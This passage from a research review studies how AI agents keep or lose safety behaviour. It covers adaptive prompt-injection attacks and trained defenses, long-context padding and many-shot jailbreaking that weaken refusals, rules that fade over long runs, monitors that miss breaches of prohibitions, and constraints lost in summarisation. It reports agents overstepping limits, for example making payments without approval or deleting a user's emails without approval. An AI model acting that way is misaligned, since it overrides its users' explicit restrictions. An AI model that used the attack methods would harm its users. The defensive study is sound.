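He, Wang and colleagues also ran their two adaptive attacks on larger models, with the same 40 tasks and limit on attempts. The more effective attack succeeded in 70 per cent of tasks against Qwen3.6-27B without extra training, 30 per cent against a version trained with an earlier method called SecOPD, and 5 per cent against the version trained with PIPETTE. For GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the attack's success rate from 92.5 to 10 per cent, even though the model's original training had already included the instruction hierarchy. The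 attacks were generated by models with only 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A more capable attacker who knew about PIPETTE's two checks might do better.

Neither team ran its adaptive attacks on CaMeL. CaMeL's protection against extra tool calls comes from the software that executes the plan, so rewording an injection shouldn't defeat it.

### How much should depend on the model?

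The case for relying on the model is stronger now. PIPETTE made hijacking much rarer, even when attackers could adapt, with little loss of ordinary usefulness. Commercial models have improved too, as GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's own test showed. Fewer successful attacks mean fewer people harmed, even if the rate never reaches zero. A resistant model can also do work that a fixed plan can't, such as following a maintenance page while ignoring a false approval on it.

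A measured rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. Removing the restart command gives a guarantee, provided the software has no flaw that lets the agent get around the restriction. AttriGuard and AGENTSYS also act outside the main model, but they don't give that kind of guarantee because they use other language models to rewrite text or judge calls.

Strict limits make most sense for actions that are rare, harmful and easy to name in advance. The company could have the harness hold every restart until the engineer approves it, and let the assistant read logs and run harmless checks freely. The engineer would still depend on the assistant for the facts, so a ticket that misled it about the fault could lead her to approve an unnecessary database restart.

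## Does a long context weaken the refusals a model learned in training?

The operations assistant would probably refuse to help steal customers' card numbers, even if nobody had given it a rule against theft. But whether it refuses depends on the whole context, which might include 100,000 tokens of logs. With that much text, the model could fail to identify what the user asked for, or it could interpret the request correctly and carry it out anyway. Researchers have studied the first problem for years but have only recently begun to study the second in agents.

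### Finding a fact in a long text

The best-known early result on the first problem is *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues (2024). *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, by Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), summarises its finding that models often struggled to retrieve information from the middle of a long input and did better with material near the beginning or end. "Context rot", the title of a 2025 report by Hong and colleagues, is a broader term. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* explains it as performance that gets worse the more information a model processes.

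Current models are much better at finding particular items in a long text. On MRCR v2, which tests this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent at a million tokens and Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent, The Decoder reports. According to R&D World, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 per cent at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3 per cent at a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3 per cent for that model on texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A leading model will therefore usually find a request in a long context, but these scores don't measure whether it will refuse a harmful one.

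### Padding an agent's context

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals in agents directly, using AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful and benign tasks to complete in several steps with simulated tools. A harmful task might be to create a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The researchers chose the easiest version of each of the 44 tasks, which lists the steps and names the first tool, so that failures would be more likely to come from the long context than from the difficulty of the tasks.

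The researchers then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. This padding was random tokens, fiction, articles and textbook passages related to the type of task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. It came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material that a user adds later. Each run received a rubric score from 0 to 1 for the steps completed, such as calling the right tools in the right order. A language model judged separately whether the agent had refused.

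The table shows what happened as the researchers added random tokens after the task.

| Model | Claimed context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M tokens | About 5% → nearly 40% at 200,000 | Fell to about a third | 80% → 40% |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length up to 150,000 | Low, with a slight fall | Stable to 10,000, not tested further |
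| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slight fall up to 50,000, then a jump near the limit | Rose up to 50,000, then returned to about its first level | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | About 80% → 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 | Fell to zero at 200,000 |

The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives about 10 per cent, while the results section reports that the rate halved from 80 per cent. It fell sharply in either case, and GPT-4.1-nano's rose sharply under the same padding. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore call the shifts unpredictable. They suggest that the models' safety training may differ, in which case a remedy that works for one model may not work for another.

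On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues think this is because the model then has to connect its next action with an instruction a long way back, which it rarely had to do in training. A real run is closer to the case where padding follows the task, since tool results accumulate after the user's request.

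The kind of padding made a clear difference only for GPT-4.1-nano. Its score on harmful tasks was highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. None of the padding was code or logs, which take up much of a working agent's context.

### An agent that fails is not refusing

An agent that does no harm at 200,000 tokens may simply have become too confused to do anything. Suppose an agent refuses a share *r* of harmful tasks and has an average score of *s* on the others. If refused runs score nothing, its overall score on harmful tasks is

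$$H = (1-r)\,s$$

For GPT-4.1-nano, *r* rose from about 0.05 to 0.40. That alone would have reduced *H* to 63 per cent of its starting value (0.60/0.95). *H* actually fell to about a third, so *s* must have fallen to about 53 per cent of its starting value. This is close to the halving on benign tasks, which suggests that lost ability reduced the harm at least as much as the extra refusals did. The calculation is rough because the published figures are approximate and a run can earn some credit before the agent refuses.

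Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it also scored zero on benign tasks, so it was too impaired to carry out the harmful tasks it did not refuse. Both Grok and GPT-4.1-nano had mostly become less capable, but refusal rates alone would make Grok look more dangerous and GPT-4.1-nano look safer. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because it remained capable, and with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less and did slightly better on harmful tasks.

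Scoring refusals and completed steps separately reveals this problem but doesn't explain why an agent refused. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. For example, an agent might decline because it can't make sense of 200,000 random tokens, and the judge would still count a refusal. The companies that provided access to the models may also have applied their own safety filters.

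A better measure of safety would be the gap between refusal rates on harmful and benign tasks at each context length. If both rates rise together, the agent refuses more tasks of both kinds but is no better at recognising harm. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, likewise tests whether an agent refuses only when it should.

In a small percentage of refused tasks, the agent refused too late, after calling at least one tool. For example, an agent might run the searches needed for a smear campaign and only then decline to post the result. The proportion of these late refusals grew with the length of the context, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

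In a different experiment, Shah and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with harmless text and measured refusals separately from failures at the task. As the text got longer, two small, old models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both refused less often. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 23.7 to 58.8 per cent, but Mistral's fell slightly, from 58 to 54.5 per cent, because it got worse at the task.

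### When the harmful request is plain

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests inside the text of books and tested 15 models without tools. When the request appeared in full, the average safety ratio was 100 per cent with no added text, 96 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 95 per cent at 64,000. Most of the decline came from a few models. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio fell from 100 to 55 per cent, while those of GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100 per cent.

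A high safety ratio doesn't necessarily mean the model refused, because the ratio counts every answer that doesn't fully carry out the harmful request, including failed attempts. Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B benign requests in the same form, and its accuracy fell from 95 per cent with no added text to 75 per cent at 64,000 tokens. At that length, its safety ratio on harmful requests was 99 per cent. If it handled the harmful requests similarly, it may have failed to carry out up to a quarter of them without refusing.

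When requests only implied their harmful purpose, the average safety ratio was 55 per cent with no added text and 42 per cent at 64,000 tokens. Lost ability can't explain these results, because GPT-OSS-20B could still infer benign purposes from the same kinds of clues almost every time. It probably inferred many of the harmful purposes too and answered anyway. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio at 64,000 tokens rose from 12 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 63 per cent at its highest.

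### Is length itself the problem?

Padding a harmful request makes the context longer and the request a smaller share of it, so if a model refuses less, either change might be the reason.

In the earliest work in this area, Anil and colleagues (2024) showed that many examples of harmful answers in the context can lead a model to give another, an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that length mattered more than content, as even meaningless text could weaken a model's safety.

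*LongGuard* (2026) more directly separates the effect of input length from that of the share of the input that is unsafe, though it tests guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe and don't act on requests. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, these models' detection of unsafe content fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their recognition of safe content barely changed. Detection fell from about 76 to 25 per cent when the researchers lengthened the input with harmless filler, but only from 85 to 68 per cent when they repeated the unsafe content, which kept its share high. Most of the decline therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe content, and a smaller part from length.

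The same may be true of refusals, since a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it. But the proportions could be quite different for an agent, because it is usually also trying to complete a task, while a guard model only checks for harmful content.

### Evidence from models of 2026

The four models in *When Refusals Fail* all date from 2025. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, but they varied tool use rather than the amount of padding. They gave 11 models harmful requests with an image, such as asking how to pickpocket the person in a photograph. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming, labelling images, reading text and running code. The table gives the share of harmful requests that some of the newer models failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

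| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

All 11 models refused less often with tools, on all three benchmarks. This pattern is more consistent than the one Hadeliya and colleagues found with padding, although most of the drops are modest. The measure covers only refusals, so it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

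Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request loses influence as tool results accumulate. When they gave a model tools and repeated requests it had refused without them, it almost always refused again if it called no tools, but its refusals failed more often after one call, and more often still after two or three. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model chose how many calls to make, and a model that is going to refuse has little reason to call a tool, such as one that zooms in on a photograph, before doing so.

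A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and failures to refuse fell by an average of 7.6 per cent. Every model they tested improved, so the distance between the request and the answer probably matters, although a reminder might help even if distance had no effect.

The content of the tool results seems to matter less. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, models failed to refuse 34.2 per cent of requests, against 34.0 per cent with the real tool. A few such calls probably add far less text than the 100,000 tokens at which Hadeliya and colleagues saw agents break down. Refusals can therefore weaken while the context is still fairly short. A developer who tests them only in a chat without tools would overestimate how often the agent refuses.

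Long conversations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with simulated users who tried to get harmful answers. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's rate of safe responses fell to 15 per cent, the lowest in the study. About 100 turns into conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, the model's responses kept getting less safe even as the user's messages became safer. By then the context also contained the model's earlier concessions, which may have made further concessions more likely regardless of the conversation's length.

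## Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements as the context grows?

The engineer stated her rule about restarts in a single sentence, and by the assistant's thirtieth tool call, 100,000 tokens may follow that sentence. Suppose she also required the incident number in every reply. The assistant might keep meeting that requirement after it has stopped following the rule about restarts, which is a prohibition.

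In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials on 12 models to test whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements. Each trial was a scripted conversation in which a model investigated a cache timeout on a website, using simulated tools that returned fixed data. At the second turn, the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules in it. The user then asked about specific logs and processes, and after turn 5 only told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed account of the incident, and a program checked the model's reply against the rules.

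Gamage used only formatting rules, which a program can check exactly and which safety training doesn't cover. The three requirements were to begin with "STATUS:", include an incident ID and end with an audit marker. The five prohibitions were against using bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

The conversation had three versions, one of them with no added text. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-management tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third instead added descriptions of 20 monitoring tools, slightly longer but with no cloud or security content, to test whether any long text would have the same effect. Most combinations of model, version and depth had 30 trials.

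With no added text, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16. It included the incident ID in every trial at every depth.

### When does compliance fall below half?

Gamage reduces the decline to one number, the Safe Turn Depth. This is the turn at which compliance with a rule drops to 50 per cent in the version with cloud-tool descriptions. Suppose compliance is $c_1$ at turn $t_1$, the last tested depth above 50 per cent, and $c_2$ at turn $t_2$, the first below it. A straight line between the two points crosses 50 per cent at turn

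$$d=t_1+(t_2-t_1)\,\frac{c_1-0.5}{c_1-c_2}$$

The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points.

| Version | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No added text | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Cloud-tool descriptions | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

With the cloud tools, the model complied in 16 of 30 trials at turn 10 and 11 of 30 at turn 13, so the calculation is

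$$d=10+3\times\frac{0.533-0.5}{0.533-0.367}\approx 10.6$$

This is the published value, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. The word "safe" also overstates the model's reliability at this depth, where it breaks the rule half the time. An operator who could tolerate only one breach in 100 would have no safe depth here, because Mistral already used bullet points in more than a quarter of trials at turn 5.

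Gamage gives Qwen 3.5 a Safe Turn Depth of 7.1. That figure matches the version with no added text, in which compliance fell from 60 per cent at turn 5 to 37 per cent at turn 10. It can't come from the version with cloud tools, where Qwen avoided bullet points in at most 13 per cent of trials.

### What a monitor would miss

At turn 13, with the cloud tools present, Mistral included the required incident ID in every final reply but used prohibited bullet points in 63 per cent of them. A monitor that checks only for the ID would report perfect compliance. Gamage argues that companies could miss breaches of security rules in the same way, because many of those rules are prohibitions and audit trails usually record required outputs.

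In the database example, a dashboard might check that each of the assistant's messages contains the incident number. A message reporting an unapproved restart would still contain the number and pass the check. A monitor that checks only requirements would miss every breach of a prohibition, whether breaches became more common as the context grew or stayed at the same low rate throughout.

### How many of the prohibitions faded?

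Gamage recorded compliance with each rule over time for only four of the 12 models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in two of 363 trials. The next table gives the other three models' compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 with no added text.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident ID | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
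| End with the audit marker | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The rule against bullet points faded badly in two models, and the rule against code blocks faded in one. The other prohibitions held almost as well as the best requirements. At turn 25, Qwen followed the five prohibitions 79 per cent of the time on average and the three requirements 78 per cent. The requirements average was that low because Qwen often left out the audit marker. In Nemotron, the gap between prohibitions and requirements changed mainly because the model got better at following the requirements.

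Gamage reports a *p*-value below $10^{-33}$ for Mistral, but that is for a test of whether prohibitions failed more often than requirements overall. A separate regression tests whether failures of prohibitions grew faster with depth. For Mistral it gives *p* = 0.040, which is much weaker evidence. The regression was unreliable for Qwen, which almost always used bullet points once the cloud tools were present.

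Gamage also counts a trial as showing the asymmetry if the model meets all three requirements and breaks at least one of the five prohibitions. With more prohibitions than requirements, the model has more chances to break a prohibition. If it kept each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all three requirements in 86 per cent of trials and all five prohibitions in 77 per cent.

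For the remaining eight models, Gamage reports only how often each broke at least one rule, whether a prohibition or a requirement. Several, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, were already old when tested in March and April 2026. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial, so its rate couldn't rise with depth. With no added text, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 16 per cent at turn 5 to 27 per cent at turn 25, while GPT-4.1's fell from 10 to 3 per cent.

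### Does the extra text dilute the rule?

Gamage attributes the failures to dilution. Across 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the turn number had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.78). A conversation with few turns but long tool results should therefore be as risky as one with many turns and the same number of tokens.

Mistral's results don't fit this well. Adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5, but with 30 trials in each version, the difference could be due to chance. From turn 10 on, the extra tokens made no consistent difference, and the Safe Turn Depth would be 10.6 with or without them. Something else that builds up over the turns, such as the model's own replies, may matter more.

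The results with the neutral monitoring-tool descriptions also suggest that length alone doesn't explain the effect. The cloud-tool descriptions raised the share of trials with a broken rule by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral descriptions were longer, but they produced only 38 per cent of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Related text may compete more strongly with the rules than unrelated text does. Gamage didn't test the neutral descriptions on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, so it is unknown whether this also holds for them.

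The proposed mechanism is attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. The weights add up to one, so if the model spread them evenly, a rule's share would shrink as the context grew. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measures the share that goes to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped between turns, so the weights were not spread evenly. Adherence to the system prompt worsened as the share dropped, but the paper does not claim to show that one caused the other.

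Attention weights may not measure influence well. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives the same decline in the prompt's share when attention is spread evenly, but notes that some tokens attract a lot of weight without carrying any information specific to the prompt. Gamage had no access to the commercial models' weights and presents the attention explanation as a hypothesis.

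Dilution alone also can't explain why the requirements and prohibitions behaved differently. All eight rules were in one short file, so the text that followed pushed the incident-ID rule and the bullet-point rule equally far back.

### Other explanations for the difference

A model can meet a requirement, such as including the incident ID, at any one point in a reply, but it must follow a prohibition, such as the ban on bullet points, throughout. If each line of a reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a bullet point, a 30-line reply has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, and a 110-line reply has a 33 per cent chance. Longer final replies could therefore have produced a decline like Mistral's even if the rule affected each line as strongly as before. Gamage did not adjust for reply length.

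The same arithmetic applies to actions. Longer runs give the assistant more opportunities to break a rule, so an engineer who saw more breaches in them might wrongly conclude that the rule was fading.

Earlier replies can also act as examples. Each time the model writes the incident ID, it adds another copy to the context, and models tend to continue patterns they find there. A reply that follows the ban on bullet points contains no comparable reminder, and a reply that uses them sets an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges both effects but doubts that copying explains everything, partly because Nemotron often missed the requirements at turn 5. But copying depends on earlier replies, so it would produce roughly this pattern of low compliance at first and near-perfect compliance later.

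In the final request, the user asks for a clear, detailed summary with a full timeline and the affected components, and many models would answer with a list. That could explain why models broke the ban on bullet points so much more often than the ban on the word "however". It can't explain the decline by itself, since the request was the same at every depth.

Some rules oppose what a model would do by default. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99 per cent of coding rules that matched their usual habits and clearly fewer of those that opposed them. It suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because a prohibition requires the model to suppress a solution it would otherwise produce. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) likewise describes negative instructions that only partly suppress the forbidden output. In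 Gamage's test, avoiding "however" takes little effort, while avoiding bullet points means overriding a strong habit.

### Tests in longer conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real users' requests, such as answering snarkily or avoiding pronouns. It included only rules that models usually break unless told to follow them. When a model had to follow one such rule throughout, compliance fell by an average of 26 per cent between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12 per cent. Fading therefore isn't peculiar to Gamage's script, but *SEQUOR* does not report prohibitions and requirements separately.

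In some conversations, they also replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to its original level, although the conversation was no shorter, and then often declined faster than before. If a rule's influence depended on its share of the tokens, a rule introduced at turn 41 should have been weak from the start. The recovery fits better with compliance falling as the rule gets further away, or with the model copying its own recent replies, since it has not yet broken the new rule.

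*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no fading in conversations of four to ten turns. The 14 models tested followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. The number of rules made more difference. Models met every formatting rule in 33.4 per cent of tasks with one rule but only 12.5 per cent of tasks with three, mostly because each extra rule was another chance to fail.

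Their design may matter because the models wrote only the final reply. A strong model had written the earlier replies when the researchers built the test, so a weak model's early mistakes couldn't spread through the conversation. In the studies by Gamage and by Canaverde and colleagues, each model continued from its own replies. This is consistent with copied errors causing much of the fading, but ten turns may also be too few for fading to appear.

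Requirements can fade as well. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, and checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6 per cent. At a constant rate, that would reduce compliance from 90 per cent to about 79 per cent after 15 more functions, but the actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. It also appeared in only two of the three longer coding tasks.

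The comments on earlier functions remained visible, but these examples of past compliance didn't fully prevent later omissions. Unlike Gamage's incident ID, the comment had to appear repeatedly within one piece of work, which gave the agent many chances to omit it. This pattern fits the explanation based on opportunities better than the idea that requirements generally last longer than prohibitions. McMillan also varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable effect on compliance. McMillan noticed the decline within sessions only during the analysis, so it needs confirmation.

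Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 256 rules for coding agents. They report that failures were concentrated among rules that require action, the opposite of what Gamage's result would suggest. But they compared failures overall, and a rule that models often break from the start may not be broken more often as the context grows. All 12 models did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that opposed their defaults. Whether a rule opposes a model's defaults may therefore predict failure better than whether it forbids or requires something.

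### When the prohibition protects something real

Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", because both suppress something the model might otherwise write and training reinforces neither. But models are inclined to use bullet points in most long answers and to reveal a hostname in few. A restart is also a separate tool call, which gives the agent a chance to reconsider. On the other hand, many security rules are harder to apply than a ban on a symbol. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chat agent in a randomised trial, found that the agent responded to changes in countable rules, such as limits on length, but often ignored rules about its manner. Told not to be too agreeable, it still validated the user in 51.7 per cent of its turns. Gamage proposes a test with real security rules as the next experiment.

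*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came close to that in simulated workplaces. An agent could fully complete each task only by breaking a prohibition, for example by making a payment without a required approval. The prohibition was either in an internal document that the task mentioned or in the user's own instruction. Across 12 open-weight models, agents broke it in 32.2 per cent of tasks when it was in the document and 4.7 per cent when the user stated it.

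Gemma 4 31B, which had almost perfect scores in Gamage's test, broke the document's rule in 66.0 per cent of tasks and the user's in 1.5 per cent. Gamage's rules were also in a file, but the user had told the model to acknowledge them, and none prevented it from finishing its work. An agent's compliance with rules that don't hinder its work may be a poor guide to whether it will follow one that blocks its goal.

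Lost text can't explain most of these violations. When the harness urged agents to finish, 98.3 per cent of document-rule violations came from agents that had received the rule before they first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. *ContextCov* (2026) separates agents that fail to take account of a rule from those that put a common habit or finishing the task ahead of it, and most of the sampled cases look like the second kind. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not vary context length on its own, so their results don't show whether agents would have broken the rules more often in a longer context.

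In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, first breaches of permissions often came early in a run, which suggests that fading isn't the main cause. Of the runs that achieved every required outcome, 35 per cent had their first breach in the first third, and the median first breach came 42 per cent of the way through. These figures don't exclude some fading, because the first of several breaches is by definition the earliest and some tasks may call for the relevant permission early. Runs with breaches were longer than those without, at 80 steps against 56, but the average difference was only six steps when the same model did the same task.

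Even a leading model can restate a prohibition and then break it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot arm and told it in the prompt not to touch an obstacle. Without extra tools for planning a safe route, it avoided moving the obstacle in only about 34 per cent of attempts. The researchers suggest that such rules weaken as the context grows, but they did not measure this. They attribute the collisions mainly to poor planning, since the agent identified the obstacle correctly and then took the shortest path.

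## What happens to rules when an agent's history is summarised?

GPT-6 Astra touched the obstacle even though the rule against it was in its prompt. After compaction, an agent may not have the rule in its context at all. The engineer gave the rule about restarts in an ordinary message, so the agent keeps it only if the summary includes it.

### How a harness compacts a history

The harness counts tokens as the run goes on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition for compaction as

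$$\ell(H^t)\ \ge\ \alpha L_{\max}$$

Here $\ell(H^t)$ is the length of the history at turn *t*, $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can take in, and α is a fraction the developer chooses. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.8, the harness compacts at about 102,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses wait until the context is 90 to 95 per cent full. Others compact much earlier because long contexts make models less accurate. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

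When the history reaches the threshold, the harness usually pauses the agent and asks a model to summarise it. This is normally the same model that is doing the task, though a harness can use a cheaper one. In OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues studied, the new context contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, but not the user's first message. Some other harnesses also keep the last few turns or the current files word for word.

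The agent then works from the summary until the context fills up again. The next summary covers the old summary and whatever came after it, so if one summary omits a rule, the agent won't see that rule again unless someone restates it or the agent finds it in a file.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the summaries that replaced them. Summaries of longer histories were not much longer. With one model and prompt, they averaged 672 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 for histories of 100,000. When an agent runs for longer, a single sentence from the engineer therefore competes with far more text for about the same space in the summary.

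### Why the goal survives and the limits often don't

Under Anthropic's default summarisation instruction, the model must include whatever will help the agent continue, so it has to guess what that will be. The ban on restarts doesn't matter until the agent is about to restart something, and the investigation can go on just as well without it. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can continue without its rules but needs them to continue correctly.

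The agent can also recover much of what a summary leaves out about the work itself by rereading the log, the code or its own notes. But it can't recover the engineer's rule this way, because the rule was only in her message.

The agent's later behaviour may not look wrong, either. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out that every step after compaction follows from the summary, so the agent's actions are consistent with any mistake it contains. About 90 per cent of the failures they studied in coding and web browsing were omissions, and others were distortions. In one distortion, a user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the agent did so.

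Their system lets the agent keep working from the full history while another model writes the summary, then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime. This improved task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the comparison would probably miss the engineer's rule, because it covered only two to four steps on average and the rule might not come up for another 30.

Summaries still lose rules when the model writing them is told to include them. This happens with OpenCode's instruction, which covers constraints that should persist, and with the instruction from Pi, which the personal assistant OpenClaw uses and which has a separate section for constraints.

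### How many constraints survive?

Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, their term for a user's prohibitions and requirements about how to do a task, which continue to apply as the work goes on. Their test suite, CONPACT (which Salle and colleagues call COMPINT), has 15 constraints, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf. They added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long histories of tool use, 50 of web research and 50 of ordinary chat. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether the compacted text still contained the constraint, and its results matched a human's on all 50 examples they compared.

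| What compacted the history | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's instruction | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's instruction | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's instruction | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's instruction | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's instruction | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

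The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. On average, 17 per cent of the constraints survived. Later papers often cite this figure, but it is a poor estimate for any particular agent because it averages 24 combinations of method and type of history equally. Two of the methods write no summary and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints on average, with a range of 7 to 98 per cent depending on the instruction and the history.

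Constraints were more likely to survive summarisation if the user stated them later. When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use histories with Pi's instruction, 36 per cent of constraints in the first user message survived, compared with 57 per cent in the middle one and 80 per cent in the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because the later constraints were closer to the instruction to summarise. The engineer stated her rule with her original request, which is the worst of the three positions. In the same setting, calling the constraint important raised survival from 24 to 38 per cent when the user hadn't also said that it applied to the whole session.

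A rule may lose much of its influence before the harness compacts the history. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could write replies and call tools freely. It acted in line with six of the constraints 28 per cent of the time when nobody had stated them, 73 per cent when they were in the full history, 32 per cent after compaction, and almost 100 per cent when the researchers added the constraint after the summary. The long history had therefore already weakened the constraints, and compaction removed nearly all of their remaining effect.

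Wang and colleagues also recreated an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported that her OpenClaw assistant had started deleting her emails, apparently after a compaction. In the experiment, a user asked gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then took 20 summaries and continued from each five times, with messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

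The summary had lost the condition in 28 of the 30 continuations where the agent deleted emails. The agent deleted emails in 37 per cent of the 75 continuations without the condition and 8 per cent of the 25 with it. These percentages are rough, since only five of the 20 summaries kept the condition.

### The same request before and after a summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect on more models. In each of the nine tasks in Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent receives a rule, does a series of harmless jobs and is then asked to do something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to someone outside the company. A program checks whether the agent's tool call would have the forbidden effect. Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, making 1,323 runs, of which 189 tested ordinary compaction.

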